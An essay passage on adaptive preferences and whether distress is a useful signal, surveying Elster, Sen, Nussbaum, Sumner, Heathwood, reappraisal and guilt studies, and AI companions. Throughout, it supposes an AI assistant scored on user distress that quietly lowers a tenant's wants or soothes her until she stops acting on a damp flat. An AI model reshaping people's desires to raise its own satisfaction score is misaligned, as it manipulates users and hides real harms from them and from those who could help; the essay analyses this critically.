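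An *adaptive preference* is a desire that has shrunk or shifted in this way to fit a person's restricted options. Elster thinks the discomfort of wanting what one can't have causes this change without the person noticing. He contrasts it with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately reshapes her desires, as the runner does if she sets out to learn to love swimming. He also thinks that people who adapt unconsciously tend to think less of what they can't have, while those who plan tend to learn to value the options that remain.

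Elster also distinguishes changed wants from changed beliefs. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his bosses are afraid of his talent, which is a false belief about them. Or he may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which need not involve any factual mistake.

If an AI lowers the tenant's *d* without her asking, the change fits neither of Elster's categories. Somebody designed the change or at least rewarded it, as in character planning, but the tenant didn't plan it, and she may be as unaware of it as the fox is of his. If she asks the assistant to help her care less about the flat until her lease runs out in June, she is doing character planning. The assistant could use the same comforting words in both cases, so a reader couldn't distinguish them from its reply alone.

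The economist Amartya Sen applied the problem to poverty, arguing that people who have had little all their lives learn to hope for little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their reports of satisfaction understate how deprived they are. His best-known evidence is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Many widowers called their health poor or indifferent and hardly any widows did, although widows were if anything more deprived. He also pointed out that people in Kerala, which has some of the best schooling and longest life expectancy in India, reported more illness than people in much poorer states. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to where help is needed, even if some of the gap between states arises because people who see doctors can name what is wrong with them.

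Martha Nussbaum built this into a political theory in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes village women in southern India who lacked clean water and enough food, but didn't think of themselves as unhealthy until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with. Another woman she describes, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for years for less pay than the men and seemed to accept it as the way things were. Nussbaum argues against the view that all existing preferences should count equally in public decisions. If women like Jayamma really prefer their situation, that view gives a government no reason to change it. She proposes instead that constitutions guarantee everyone certain capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them. People may decide not to use a capability, as someone with plenty of food may choose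 to fast.

### In defence of adapted preferences

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks Nussbaum has misread her own cases. Jayamma took the lower wage because it was the only one on offer. This shows that she preferred it to no wage, but not that she preferred it to the men's wage. To show that, she would have to turn down an offer of equal pay. Deprived people often settle for what they can get while still wanting more, and Baber argues that we regard them as badly off because they aren't living as they would prefer to if they had other options and knew about them. A theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences can therefore explain why they are badly off without a special category of deformed preferences.

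Baber adds that people who really have acquired a taste for poor conditions are usually still better off getting what they like. A prisoner who has grown fond of the prison stew gains nothing if the guards take it away. His life is bad because he can't have the other things he would like.

This is a good corrective to inferring people's wishes from their behaviour, but it depends heavily on the phrase "and knew about them". Before the programme reached the village, the women may not have actually wanted a standard of health they had never seen. If their welfare depends on what they *would* want once they knew more, the theory already corrects people's preferences to some extent. It also doesn't resolve the case of the fully informed contented slave, who knows about freedom and would turn it down.

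Donald Bruckner defends adaptation in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). Nearly everybody's wants depend on what is available. People fall in love with somebody they have met and want careers that exist in their country. It would be absurd to discount all of these wants, so Bruckner proposes to separate the good ones from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. If a swimmer thinks about how she came to love swimming and is happy to keep the desire, she has good reason to pursue it.

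Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that adaptation is never what makes a preference defective. If Jayamma's acceptance of low pay doesn't reflect what she really values, that is a reason to discount it, whether it came from adaptation, an advertisement or a passing mood. If it does reflect what she values, her adaptation is no reason to discount it.

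In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes shows how people can apply the label carelessly. Many disabled people report that they are content, and some would turn down a cure. Others often dismiss these reports as adaptive preferences. Barnes objects that they are assuming what they need to prove, which is that disability makes a life worse. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss the contentment of gay people in a hostile society, and few philosophers would accept that. A deaf woman who is told that her happiness is only a coping mechanism has good reason to feel insulted. Her listener would take any complaint about being deaf as proof that deafness is bad, and he takes her contentment as proof that she has adapted, so nothing she tells him could change his mind.

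Anyone who agrees with Barnes still has to explain how the deaf woman differs from the contented slave. A plausible difference is that slavery consists of things other people do to the slave. They take his wages and can sell his children, and this wrongs him whether or not he thinks his life is going well. We can therefore condemn slavery without claiming to know better than the slave how happy he is. Similarly, the tenant's landlord owes her a dry flat under the lease even after she has stopped wanting one.

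### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner looks for a position between trusting every report of satisfaction and overruling people for their own good. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he holds that people do well when they are happy with their lives and their happiness is *authentic*, meaning informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning more about their situation wouldn't undermine it. It is autonomous if they judge their lives by their own standards, not ones produced by indoctrination or manipulation. Sumner presumes that people's reports are authentic unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. The deaf woman's happiness counts in full. A husband's happiness is not informed if learning of his wife's infidelity would change how he feels about his life, and a slave's contentment is not autonomous if his master trained him to feel it.

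An AI that can change what people want could easily meet Sumner's information test, under which a missing fact matters only if learning it would alter the person's satisfaction. If an assistant made the tenant indifferent to the damp and to her own lungs, no fact about spores would upset her, and her contentment would pass the test. The more thoroughly a system dulls people's concerns, the fewer facts could disturb them, so Sumner's account must rely almost entirely on its autonomy requirement to rule out such contentment.

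Whether an AI could also manufacture autonomy depends on what autonomy is. If it only requires that the tenant approve of her own wants when she reflects on them, the AI can produce that approval by changing the standards she judges them by. Bruckner's test has the same weakness, and Sledge would pass both tests after his surgery in "With Folded Hands".

Sumner's concern with how people came to have their standards is more promising. Manipulation could leave the tenant in a state of mind that looks exactly like the result of an unmanipulated history, but it could not create that history. But everyone's standards come partly from other people, including parents, teachers and friends. Influence might be acceptable when it gives someone reasons that she can examine and reject. An assistant could meet this condition and still steer her by mentioning only true considerations that favour staying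 put. If she then thinks the matter over with the same assistant's help, it steers her reflection as well.

So a requirement about the history of a person's wants can exclude manufactured contentment in principle, but the tenant can't tell by introspection whether her contentment meets it, and nobody can tell from a survey of satisfied users. Checking would require a record of what she wanted before, what the assistant did, and ideally which changes to her wants she would have allowed.

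### Changing the wish to fit the world

Some philosophers doubt that changing what people want leaves them badly off in some hidden way. On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She can do this by changing the world or by changing her wants, and Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence* that both ways are equally good for her.

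His opponent is again Dorsey, who in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021) imagines an Air Force pilot called Faith. She has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the final tests or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be just as well off after the pill, but thinks taking it would be imprudent. He argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because one performs the act. Faith has no desire to remain a pilot unless she takes the pill, so that desire can't justify taking it.

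Heathwood replies with a more mundane case, in which Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white now but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it a little longer, and he will always be happy with whichever he picks. Thinking longer wouldn't teach him anything new. Dorsey's principle implies that it would be a mistake for him to keep thinking, because he would have a reason to choose grey only if he did, and this is hard to believe. Heathwood suspects that our reaction to Faith comes from a dislike of mind-altering pills, respect for her long-held ambition, and the feeling that being an astronaut is a greater achievement.

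He is probably right that a want can be good even when it results from the person's own choice. But Riesen changes his mind by thinking, and Heathwood's argument concerns people choosing for themselves, so it doesn't follow that anyone else may secretly give Faith the pill.

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a thought experiment in which minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that actually happens. The world is unchanged, but you now find it perfect, including its injustices. Because you see nothing that needs changing, you lose all motivation to act and become lethargic. Unlike the experience machine, which supplies a false world that fits your desires, this machine changes your desires to fit the real world. Both hedonists and simple desire theorists seem committed to recommending the desire machine.

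The paper traces the problem to two tempting rules for judging a change of desire. The first judges by the desires a person had beforehand, which makes almost every change a loss and implies that adults should never have given up what they wanted at five. The second judges by the desires she has afterwards, which favours more achievable desires, so she should take up woodworking instead of longing to go to Mars. But the most achievable desires are for things that have already happened, so under this rule she should use the machine. An AI scored on satisfaction at the end of a conversation in effect applies the second rule.

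Requiring that desires fit together doesn't solve this. Someone with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set. The paper proposes instead that a satisfied desire adds more to welfare the more *fitting* it is, that is, the more its object deserves to be wanted. Roughly, welfare becomes a weighted sum,

W = Σ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of a satisfied desire and *f*ᵢ is how fitting it is. To take invented numbers, suppose the tenant wants a dry home with strength 8 and gets one. If the fittingness is 0.9, this adds 7.2. If the assistant gets her to want a mouldy home just as strongly, and the fittingness is 0.1, it adds only 0.8.

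The drawback, as the paper acknowledges, is that a person's own desires no longer settle how well she is doing. What is fitting to want may vary between individuals (dog food is fitting for a dog), but somebody has to set the weights. People who dismiss disabled people's contentment would give it a low weight.

### Arneson's pill

In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove all these desires. After taking it, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would get enough of them to raise his lifetime satisfaction.

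Those replacements invite contempt, which may bias the reader. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, changes the case so that Arneson would spend his days happily reading science, and stipulates that his present life is already very good and that all his beliefs are and remain true. To compare the theories, suppose that the rest of his life would score 80 for satisfaction without the pill and 100 with it, and that he would rather not take it.

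| Theory of welfare | Is Arneson better off with the pill? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, if the new life is more pleasant |
| Satisfaction of whatever he wants at the time | Yes, by 100 to 80 |
| Satisfaction of what he wants now, fully imagining both futures | No, if he still prefers his present life |
| Preference-affecting view | No, because new desires earn no credit |
| Satisfaction weighted by fittingness | Depends on what Sam and the science are each worth wanting |
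| Sumner's authentic happiness | Doubtful, since a pill produced his new standards |
| Objective list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge | Probably not with television, less clear with science |

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends the theory in the second row. Heathwood measures a person's well-being by adding up the intensity of every satisfied desire and subtracting the intensity of every frustrated one. He counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets its object. Suppose late-night advertising makes a man crave a vacuum-powered haircutting gadget. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, he gains nothing. If he is glad to have it and stays glad, he is better off, and Heathwood sees no reason to overrule him just because the desire came from an advertisement.

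The theory can still explain why most manipulation is harmful. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river satisfies one desire, but the illness that follows frustrates many others, so the drink is bad for him on balance. Likewise, if an assistant talks the tenant out of wanting a dry flat, the damp will still frustrate her desires to sleep well and to have a healthy child. This objection does not apply to Arneson's pill, which replaces all of a person's desires at once. The theory therefore has the uncomfortable implication that a manipulator who harms his victim by changing one desire would benefit her by changing them all.

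The preference-affecting view is designed to avoid this. Its supporters favour satisfying the preferences people have, but see no value in creating new preferences to satisfy them. On this view, the new life's 100 points give Arneson no reason to take the pill, and losing Sam counts against taking it. The essay also considers a compromise that counts both the overall gain and the loss to his existing desires. If the two have equal weight, a pill life worth *N* scores (*N* − 80) − 80, so taking the pill is better for him only if that life is worth more than 160.

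The essay bases its argument on listening to people. If Arneson doesn't take the pill, the man who would have been grateful for it never exists, so nobody's wishes are ignored. This seems right about Arneson, but on the simplest form of the view, helping a child to love music also counts for nothing, since that desire too would not otherwise exist. The essay accepts that people who hold the view will probably see less reason to prevent human extinction, because they don't count the lost happiness of people who would never be born as a loss.

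Another response is to deny that anyone can compare lives with such different desires. Arneson points out that we should then be neither glad nor sad if a friend swallowed the pill by accident. Most people, and especially Sam, would be sad.

An AI that minimises distress doesn't appear in the table because it has no theory of a good life. It has a reason to give Arneson the pill if the pill removes the worry and occasional grief that come with loving people. As with the experience machine, his brief reluctance would hardly affect the score, and neither would a loss of satisfaction that caused him no pain.

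### Learning from reports and choices

Designers would more likely have an AI learn what people want and help them get it, and few would program one to shrink people's desires. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses Sen's argument to show why serving learned preferences is risky. Sen writes that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others, and she may mistakenly believe that she is entitled to no more. An AI that serves the preferences it observes would then rely on badly compromised data that reflects past discrimination.

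This could happen in the tenant's building. The tenant's flat is at 4 and she wants 10, so her distress is 6. Her neighbour, who grew up in damp rooms, wants only 3. The neighbour's flat is at 2, so her distress is 1. Suppose a housing charity's AI has the money to bring one flat up to 10. Repairing the tenant's flat removes six points of distress and repairing the neighbour's removes one, so an AI scored on total distress picks the tenant. Yet the neighbour's flat is worse, and the repair would improve it by eight points instead of six. The AI has treated the neighbour's low expectations as a sign that she needs less, though it hasn't manipulated or misled anybody.

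Watching what people do instead of asking them what they want doesn't remove the difficulty. Gabriel cites Ng and Russell's (2000) result that the same behaviour is consistent with many different goals. If the neighbour never rings the inspector, she may not mind the damp, but she may also fear eviction or not know that there is an inspector. Baber would add that paying the rent every month doesn't show that she prefers a damp flat to a dry one. An AI that infers from her silence that she is satisfied makes the same mistake Baber accuses Nussbaum of making, and makes it automatically for everyone in the building.

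Designers could have the AI estimate what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would help a neighbour who has never heard of the inspector, but it would do less for one who knows about him and long ago stopped hoping for anything better. Gabriel therefore also considers having the AI aim at people's interests, including health, shelter, education and social relationships. He thinks people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. The housing charity could measure the damp and listen to the children's chests, and it would then put the neighbour's flat first.

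Gabriel also thinks interests are not enough, because they don't settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's. He favours principles that combine people's own directions with limits on what an AI may do. Barnes's objection also shows that a measure of interests is safe to use where people agree about what is harmful. Hardly anyone disputes that mould is bad for a child's lungs, but a system that scored deafness in the same way would assume a view that many deaf people reject.

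The data gets worse if the AI also influences what people want. Suppose an assistant persuades the tenant to lower her hopes from 10 to 4. The next time the charity's system collects reports, two women report being nearly satisfied with their flats, and the system infers that people in that building don't care much about damp.

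## Distress as a signal: do calmed people stop acting?

Once the assistant has talked the tenant into wanting less, she stops complaining, and the housing charity no longer learns about the damp from her. Her distress may also have been useful to her, since distress often alerts people that something is wrong and moves them to act. If so, an AI that calms her leaves the mould on the wall and makes it less likely that anyone will remove it.

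How much harm calming does depends on the method. If the assistant tells her the mould is harmless, she loses the information. If it guides her through a breathing exercise, she still knows about the mould but may feel less urge to ring the inspector. If it only gets her to hide her distress, she may still act, but her sister hears a cheerful voice on the phone and doesn't offer to come and look at the wall.

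In the distress model, calming her could delay her call to the inspector for a long time. Suppose she rings when, and only when, her distress reaches 7. It starts at 6 and rises by 0.5 a week, so without calming she rings after two weeks. If the assistant halves both her attention and her sensitivity, as in the earlier example, the gap between her wishes and the flat must reach 28 points before her distress reaches 7. That takes 44 weeks.

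But people also act simply because they know something needs doing. Most people renew a passport without being upset about it, and a tenant who has put the call in her calendar can make it in a good mood. The argument therefore depends on the extent to which people need to be upset about a problem to act on it.

### People who cannot feel pain

Physical pain is the clearest example of useful distress, because a few people live without it. *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, though they could feel touch and warmth. They had bitten their own lips and tongues as small children, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The boy who first came to the researchers' attention performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on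 burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

These children lacked both the information that pain gives and the urge to stop what hurts. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to restore only the information. He treated people with leprosy, which destroys the nerves in the hands and feet, so that patients injure themselves without noticing. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), he describes how his team put pressure sensors in patients' gloves and shoes and connected them to a warning signal. Patients noticed the warnings but often carried on. The team then tried electric shocks on a part of the body that could still feel them. Patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock, and Brand gave up the project.

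His patients knew about the danger and could reason about it, but often didn't stop. They also disabled the alarm as soon as they could. An AI that relieves distress on request gives its users a similar way to turn off a warning.

A life without much distress can still go well. In 2019, Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman who had felt almost no pain and very little anxiety and was by all accounts happy. But she sometimes noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled her skin, and her badly worn hip had hardly troubled her before doctors found it. People who don't feel pain can learn of some injuries through other senses or from other people, though not always in time to prevent further damage.

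Emotional distress is a less reliable sign of a problem than pain from a hot stove, which nearly always comes with an injury. Somebody who feels ashamed may have done nothing wrong. Evidence about pain therefore makes it plausible that removing fear or guilt does some harm, but it can't establish how much.

### Curry and Cercas Curry against soothing chatbots

Curry and Cercas Curry think people learn from emotions as well as from pain. Someone grieving for a friend may discover only then how much the friendship meant to her. Her family may discover it too when they see her grief, and an onlooker can learn from their reaction whether people there accept open grieving. If a chatbot soothes her in private before anyone notices, they may all miss these lessons.

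They argue that whether to calm someone depends partly on who she is. A good friend may encourage anger in someone who finds it hard to stand up for herself, and may play down an arrogant man's pride even when he has earned it. Whether to calm someone also depends on whether the emotion is appropriate, and they list several ways it may not be. Fear doesn't fit the facts when there is no danger. Fear of tsunamis does fit the facts, but it is unreasonable if someone fears them because he thinks they cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman can be fitting and reasonable, but showing it may get you killed. Pleasant emotions can also be inappropriate. Delight in another person's pain may be morally objectionable, and pride in a nephew's maths results doesn't fit the facts if he cheated.

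In their view, a chatbot can't make these judgements because it doesn't understand emotions, and nobody can hold it responsible when it calms the wrong person. They conclude that conversational AI should not be used for emotional regulation.

Their reasons don't fully support that conclusion. They were writing in 2022, and an assistant that asks about the landlord's replies and reads the lease may now judge the tenant's anger about as well as a friend who has heard only her side. The company that runs the assistant can take responsibility for it. Every reply also affects the user's feelings. If the assistant gives the tenant only the inspector's phone number, she may feel relieved or brushed off. The paper's narrower claim is much easier to accept. It warns against soothing an emotion *only* because it hurts, which is what an AI scored on distress would do.

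### Reappraisal and controllable stress

If distress moves people to fix what they can, then skill at reappraisal should help those who can't change their situation and might harm those who can. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss tested this prediction in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (2013). They measured how good 170 people were at reappraisal, how severe and controllable their recent stresses had been, and how depressed they were. Better reappraisers were less depressed when their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed when it was controllable.

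One explanation is that a woman who can always talk herself into feeling better about a bad job stays in it, and the job wears her down. But the researchers couldn't assign people skills or troubles at random, so something else may explain the pattern, such as depression affecting how much control people think they have. The outcome was also depression, so the study doesn't show directly that good reappraisers left their problems unsolved. The journal later published a correction, so the corrected version is the best source for exact figures.

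A week-long study of daily life by Koval and colleagues fits the same idea. People with higher well-being reappraised more as situations became less controllable, while people with lower well-being did the opposite, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individuals' Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions*. The researchers measured well-being only once, so they can't tell whether choosing the right moment to reappraise makes people happier or happier people choose better.

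Neither study suggests that people with solvable problems should stay upset. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, Troy advises that when a person has some control, solving the problem or seeking support may do more good. The tenant also needs her assistant to help her do these things.

### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

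Researchers can measure action more directly in politics, by asking people whether they protested, gave money or volunteered. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which negative emotion usually predicted political action better than perceiving injustice did. This suggests that knowing about an injustice often isn't enough to make people act.

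They surveyed 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters in six samples. Participants reported how much they had reappraised, for example by thinking about the election in more neutral terms, and how much political action they had taken or planned. In the four samples from March and June 2017, participants watched two or three minutes of news footage about Donald Trump, then rated how successfully they had reappraised it. The last column of the table gives the standardised relationship between reappraisal and action, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means people who reappraised more reported less action.

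| Participants | Political action | Relationship with reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
| 140 Berkeley students, late 2016 | Taken since the election | −0.27 |
| 222 people online, late 2016 | Planned up to the inauguration | −0.15 |
| 145 of the same people, January 2017 | Taken since the first survey | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 285 people online, March 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.28 |
| 305 people online, March 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.22 |
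| 305 people online, June 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.19 |
| 295 people online, June 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.13 |

The relationship is modest but consistent. People's plans in late 2016 also seem to be a fair guide to their behaviour, correlating at 0.64 with what they reported doing eight weeks later. But someone who never cared much about politics will find it easy to see a defeat in neutral terms and is also unlikely to go on a march. Ford and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how liberal people considered themselves, which shrank the average relationship from −0.21 to −0.16.

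The two June studies were also experiments, which makes them more informative. The researchers told a random half of the participants to reappraise the footage, suggesting thoughts such as that the presidency would look like a "blip" in 20 years. They told the other half to immerse themselves in their feelings. In both studies, reappraisal lowered negative emotion by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.3 of a standard deviation.

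Reappraisal didn't reduce planned political action. On a scale that added up eight activities, the reappraisal group averaged 16.5 and the control group 14.9 in one study, and 16.9 and 16.6 in the other. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, and both were in the opposite direction to the prediction. A rough pooling of the two studies puts the reappraisal group about 0.08 standard deviations higher, with a 95% range from −0.08 to +0.24, which leaves room for a slight fall in action but not a large one. One of the thoughts suggested to participants in the first study was that the experience was a "wake-up call", which could have encouraged them to act. The researchers removed it from the second study, and planned action still didn't fall.

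Ford and colleagues emphasise an *indirect effect* instead. Reappraisal lowered negative emotion, and people with less negative emotion planned less action. Multiplying the two steps gives a predicted fall in planned action of 0.09 standard deviations in one study and 0.06 in the other. But the random assignment covers only the first step. The second is a correlation, and participants who felt less upset at the end may have cared less from the start. Even if the second step is causal, the predicted fall is small.

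The researchers suspect that the instructions also had an opposite effect, which hid the first. Some people may dislike being told how to think about Trump and plan more action to assert themselves. The study didn't measure this reaction, but it would matter for chatbots, since a user who notices an assistant trying to calm her may become more determined. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford says that people who reappraised felt better but were less motivated to change the system that had upset them. That describes people who reappraised on their own more accurately than people the researchers told to do it.

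Later studies strengthen the case somewhat. For *The political is personal*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) collected daily diaries from 198 Americans for two weeks and from 811 others for three weeks. On days when politics upset people, they felt worse and were more motivated to volunteer or protest. Those who reappraised or distracted themselves felt better and were less motivated. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,277 people used various methods to regulate their emotions, and they report that the results support a causal link. In *Political Is Personal*, a non-experimental study, Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026) surveyed 1,188 people five times around the 2024 election and found the same pattern. Regulating emotions successfully predicted better well-being and weaker intentions to act.

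People who calm themselves about politics tend to do less about it, and the calming probably causes a small part of that difference. Ford has since suggested that people may be able to feel better without doing less if they accept painful emotions or cultivate pleasant ones. If that's right, an assistant could comfort someone without making her passive, as long as it didn't persuade her that nothing was wrong.

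### Outrage and unfair offers

Participants in the election studies reported their plans, while those in an experiment that Ford and colleagues describe had to respond to an actual unfair offer. In the experiment, each person received take-it-or-leave-it offers of a share of some money. Participants asked to reappraise accepted more unfair offers than those who only hid their feelings.

Calming made these people easier to exploit, but it may also have left them better off. Somebody who refuses an unfair offer in this game leaves with nothing, so accepting is the better choice if the two players never meet again. But the tenant and her neighbours have to deal with the same landlord for years, and if they put up with broken promises, he has little reason to keep later ones.

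In *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification on Support for Redistributive Social Policies* (2007), Wakslak, Jost and colleagues studied outrage on behalf of others. People who considered the economic system fair felt less outrage about inequality and supported redistribution less. In an experiment, some participants read rags-to-riches stories, in which poor people succeed through hard work. These participants felt less outrage and less negative emotion, and were less willing to help disadvantaged people. Outrage at the system statistically explained the drop in support for helping, but participants' distress about themselves did not.

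This result suggests that a comforting story can weaken support for reform, but it doesn't show that the story does so by reducing outrage. Someone who comes away believing that hard work lifts people out of poverty has less reason to be outraged and also less reason to favour redistribution. The change in belief could explain both effects, even if outrage itself didn't motivate anyone to act.

### Guilt at work and making amends

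Guilt is unpleasant, but it can stop people from harming others, so someone who soothes it away can feel better at other people's expense. Feinberg, Ford and Flynn (2020), in *Rethinking reappraisal*, found that employees who used reappraisal to control guilt and shame were more satisfied with their jobs and less burnt out, but also behaved worse at work. Such behaviour includes lying about absences and stealing company property. Working MBA students who controlled guilt and shame this way also behaved less ethically in a heated practice negotiation.

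These are correlations, and people with a weak conscience may find guilt easy to dismiss, so the researchers added two experiments. In one, 245 participants in a laboratory decided three times how much of $15 to share with somebody they believed was another participant. The researchers told some to rethink the task in a way that would reduce their guilt, and told the others to pay attention. The first group kept $10.01 on average and the second kept $8.81, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Guilt rose from 2.07 to 2.60 on a seven-point scale in the second group and hardly changed in the first.

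Advice on feeling less guilty about a task may sound like permission to be selfish in it. Feinberg and colleagues recognised that participants might have guessed the study's purpose, so they made their second experiment less direct. They asked 299 people online to write about something they felt guilty about, then either to reappraise it or to accept the guilt as a natural reaction. Reappraisal lowered guilt from 4.64 to 3.35, while acceptance did not change it. Everyone then unscrambled seven words and reported how long it had taken, with $10 bonuses for the five fastest. A hidden timer recorded the true time, and the researchers counted participants as cheating if they reported a time at least five seconds shorter.

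People told to reappraise an old misdeed were more likely to cheat on a word puzzle than people told to accept their guilt. The association was weak (0.15, where 1 would be perfect) but statistically significant. It is surprising that rethinking one misdeed would affect honesty in an unrelated puzzle, so the result needs replication. The study also had no group without instructions, so accepting guilt may have made people more honest while reappraisal changed nothing.

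Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022) studied a milder method in *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation*. Across eight experiments, some participants did a short meditation focused on their breathing. The meditation lowered guilt, and people who had thought about wronging somebody were then less willing to make amends. Reduced guilt helped explain the difference. These experiments are better evidence that changing a feeling alone can change what people do than the rags-to-riches experiment is, because nobody doing a breathing exercise is told that the wrong was trivial.

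The same team found that participants who practised loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct warm wishes towards others, were more willing to make amends than those who concentrated on their breathing. Poulin and colleagues (2021) found that a brief mindfulness exercise made people who see themselves as independent less generous with their time, but made people who define themselves by their relationships more generous. A landlord who feels guilty about the damp and asks a chatbot for help with his guilt might therefore fix the flat or forget about it, depending partly on where the chatbot directs his attention.

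### Loneliness and AI companions

Loneliness differs from the other examples because the chatbot offers the company that the lonely person seems to lack. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) nevertheless fears that people will lose something if AI companions work as well as their makers hope. He adopts the neuroscientist John Cacioppo's view that loneliness is a biological signal, like hunger or thirst. Because being alone hurts, people text a friend, turn up for brunch or open a dating app.

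Loneliness also gives people a reason to be better company. If someone's friends don't share her passion for Italian futurism, she may learn to explain it differently or talk about it less. A teenager whose AI companion acts fascinated by every monologue may never learn to notice when people are bored, and an adult whose digital friend never objects may forget how to apologise. Bloom compares relieving loneliness with an AI companion to curing boredom with word games, which he likens to satisfying hunger with sweets.

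Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal, especially some who are old or have lost mental abilities. A woman who has outlived all her friends and can't leave the house gains nothing from the pain of being alone, and he considers it humane to comfort her.

The exception is reasonable, but it accounts only for what loneliness might lead the mother to do, not what it might lead others to do for her. Her daughter might visit more often if she knew how lonely her mother was, and a care home might hire someone to take residents out. If a companion keeps the mother cheerful, the daughter has less reason to come. The exception is therefore safest when other people couldn't do much either, or when the companion supplements visits. A care home that buys companions instead of hiring staff would be using Bloom's exception to make a shortage of attention less noticeable, much as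 some homes use sedatives.

In early 2024, Bloom had co-written a more enthusiastic paper, *In praise of empathic AI*, with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. They leave aside whether an AI can feel empathy and consider how its kind words affect the people who receive them. They cite a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions on Reddit. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers and found them more empathetic, though the patients themselves might have felt differently. In the team's own informal tests, ChatGPT's expressions of empathy didn't weaken with repetition or favor one ethnic or religious group, as people's often do.

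The 2024 paper acknowledged that people who get used to tireless sympathy from AI may be disappointed by the limited sympathy their friends can offer, and so end up lonelier. Bloom's later essay adds a second danger, that people will stop looking for friends because they no longer feel lonely. He still thinks that refusing to explore AI companionship can seem almost cruel to people who badly need comfort.

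His argument is weak in assuming that loneliness brings people together. Brief loneliness probably does, but Cacioppo and his colleague Louise Hawkley also found that people who stay lonely become wary of others and quick to expect rejection, which makes it harder for them to approach anyone. A companion that eases their loneliness a little might make calling a friend less frightening.

Experiments so far tell us more about people's feelings than about their social lives. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that people felt less lonely after a short chat with an AI companion. The chat helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos, mainly because people felt heard. Participants who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely, but a week is too short to find out whether they will let their friendships lapse.

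In a longer trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice, for personal or impersonal conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less. But the participants chose how much time to spend, and those already withdrawing from other people may have chatted more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have seen more of their friends without one.

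The two companion studies described earlier don't settle the question either. The month-long experiment found no discernible effect on people's social health, and the link between Character.AI use and less in-person contact is only a correlation.

Recent qualitative evidence is mixed. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions among people who turn to chatbots for support. Some valued a listener who is always available and whom they don't feel they are burdening. They may no longer ask a friend, who might have been glad to help. Others used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations with real people, which is a step towards acting on the distress. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of all users, and their posts rarely establish whether those conversations took place.

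It is therefore fairly clear that a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while, but unclear whether it makes them see less of each other. The conclusion also depends on what lonely people want. If a lonely person mainly wants someone to listen, a companion may provide that and so partly fix the cause. If she wants people who need her, remember her birthday and would miss her, the companion has only relieved the feeling. Most lonely people probably want both, and loneliness ratings taken before and after a chat can't distinguish partly fixing the cause from only relieving the feeling.

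### False alarms

Distress is a useful guide only if it is right often enough, and much of it is mistaken. People lie awake over emails that nobody minded and see doctors about harmless moles. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with his *smoke detector principle*. People sensibly put up with a smoke detector that often goes off over burnt toast, because one that missed a fire would be far worse. Nesse argues that natural selection has made fear, pain and other defences oversensitive for the same reason.

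The principle follows from a simple comparison. Let *C* be the cost of responding to an alarm, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Responding is worthwhile when

pH > C, or p > C/H

If a danger would do 100 times as much harm as responding to it, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Even an ideally designed alarm will therefore go off mostly when there is no danger. Nesse infers that doctors can often block pain, fever or anxiety without doing harm, because the defence wasn't needed in most individual cases.

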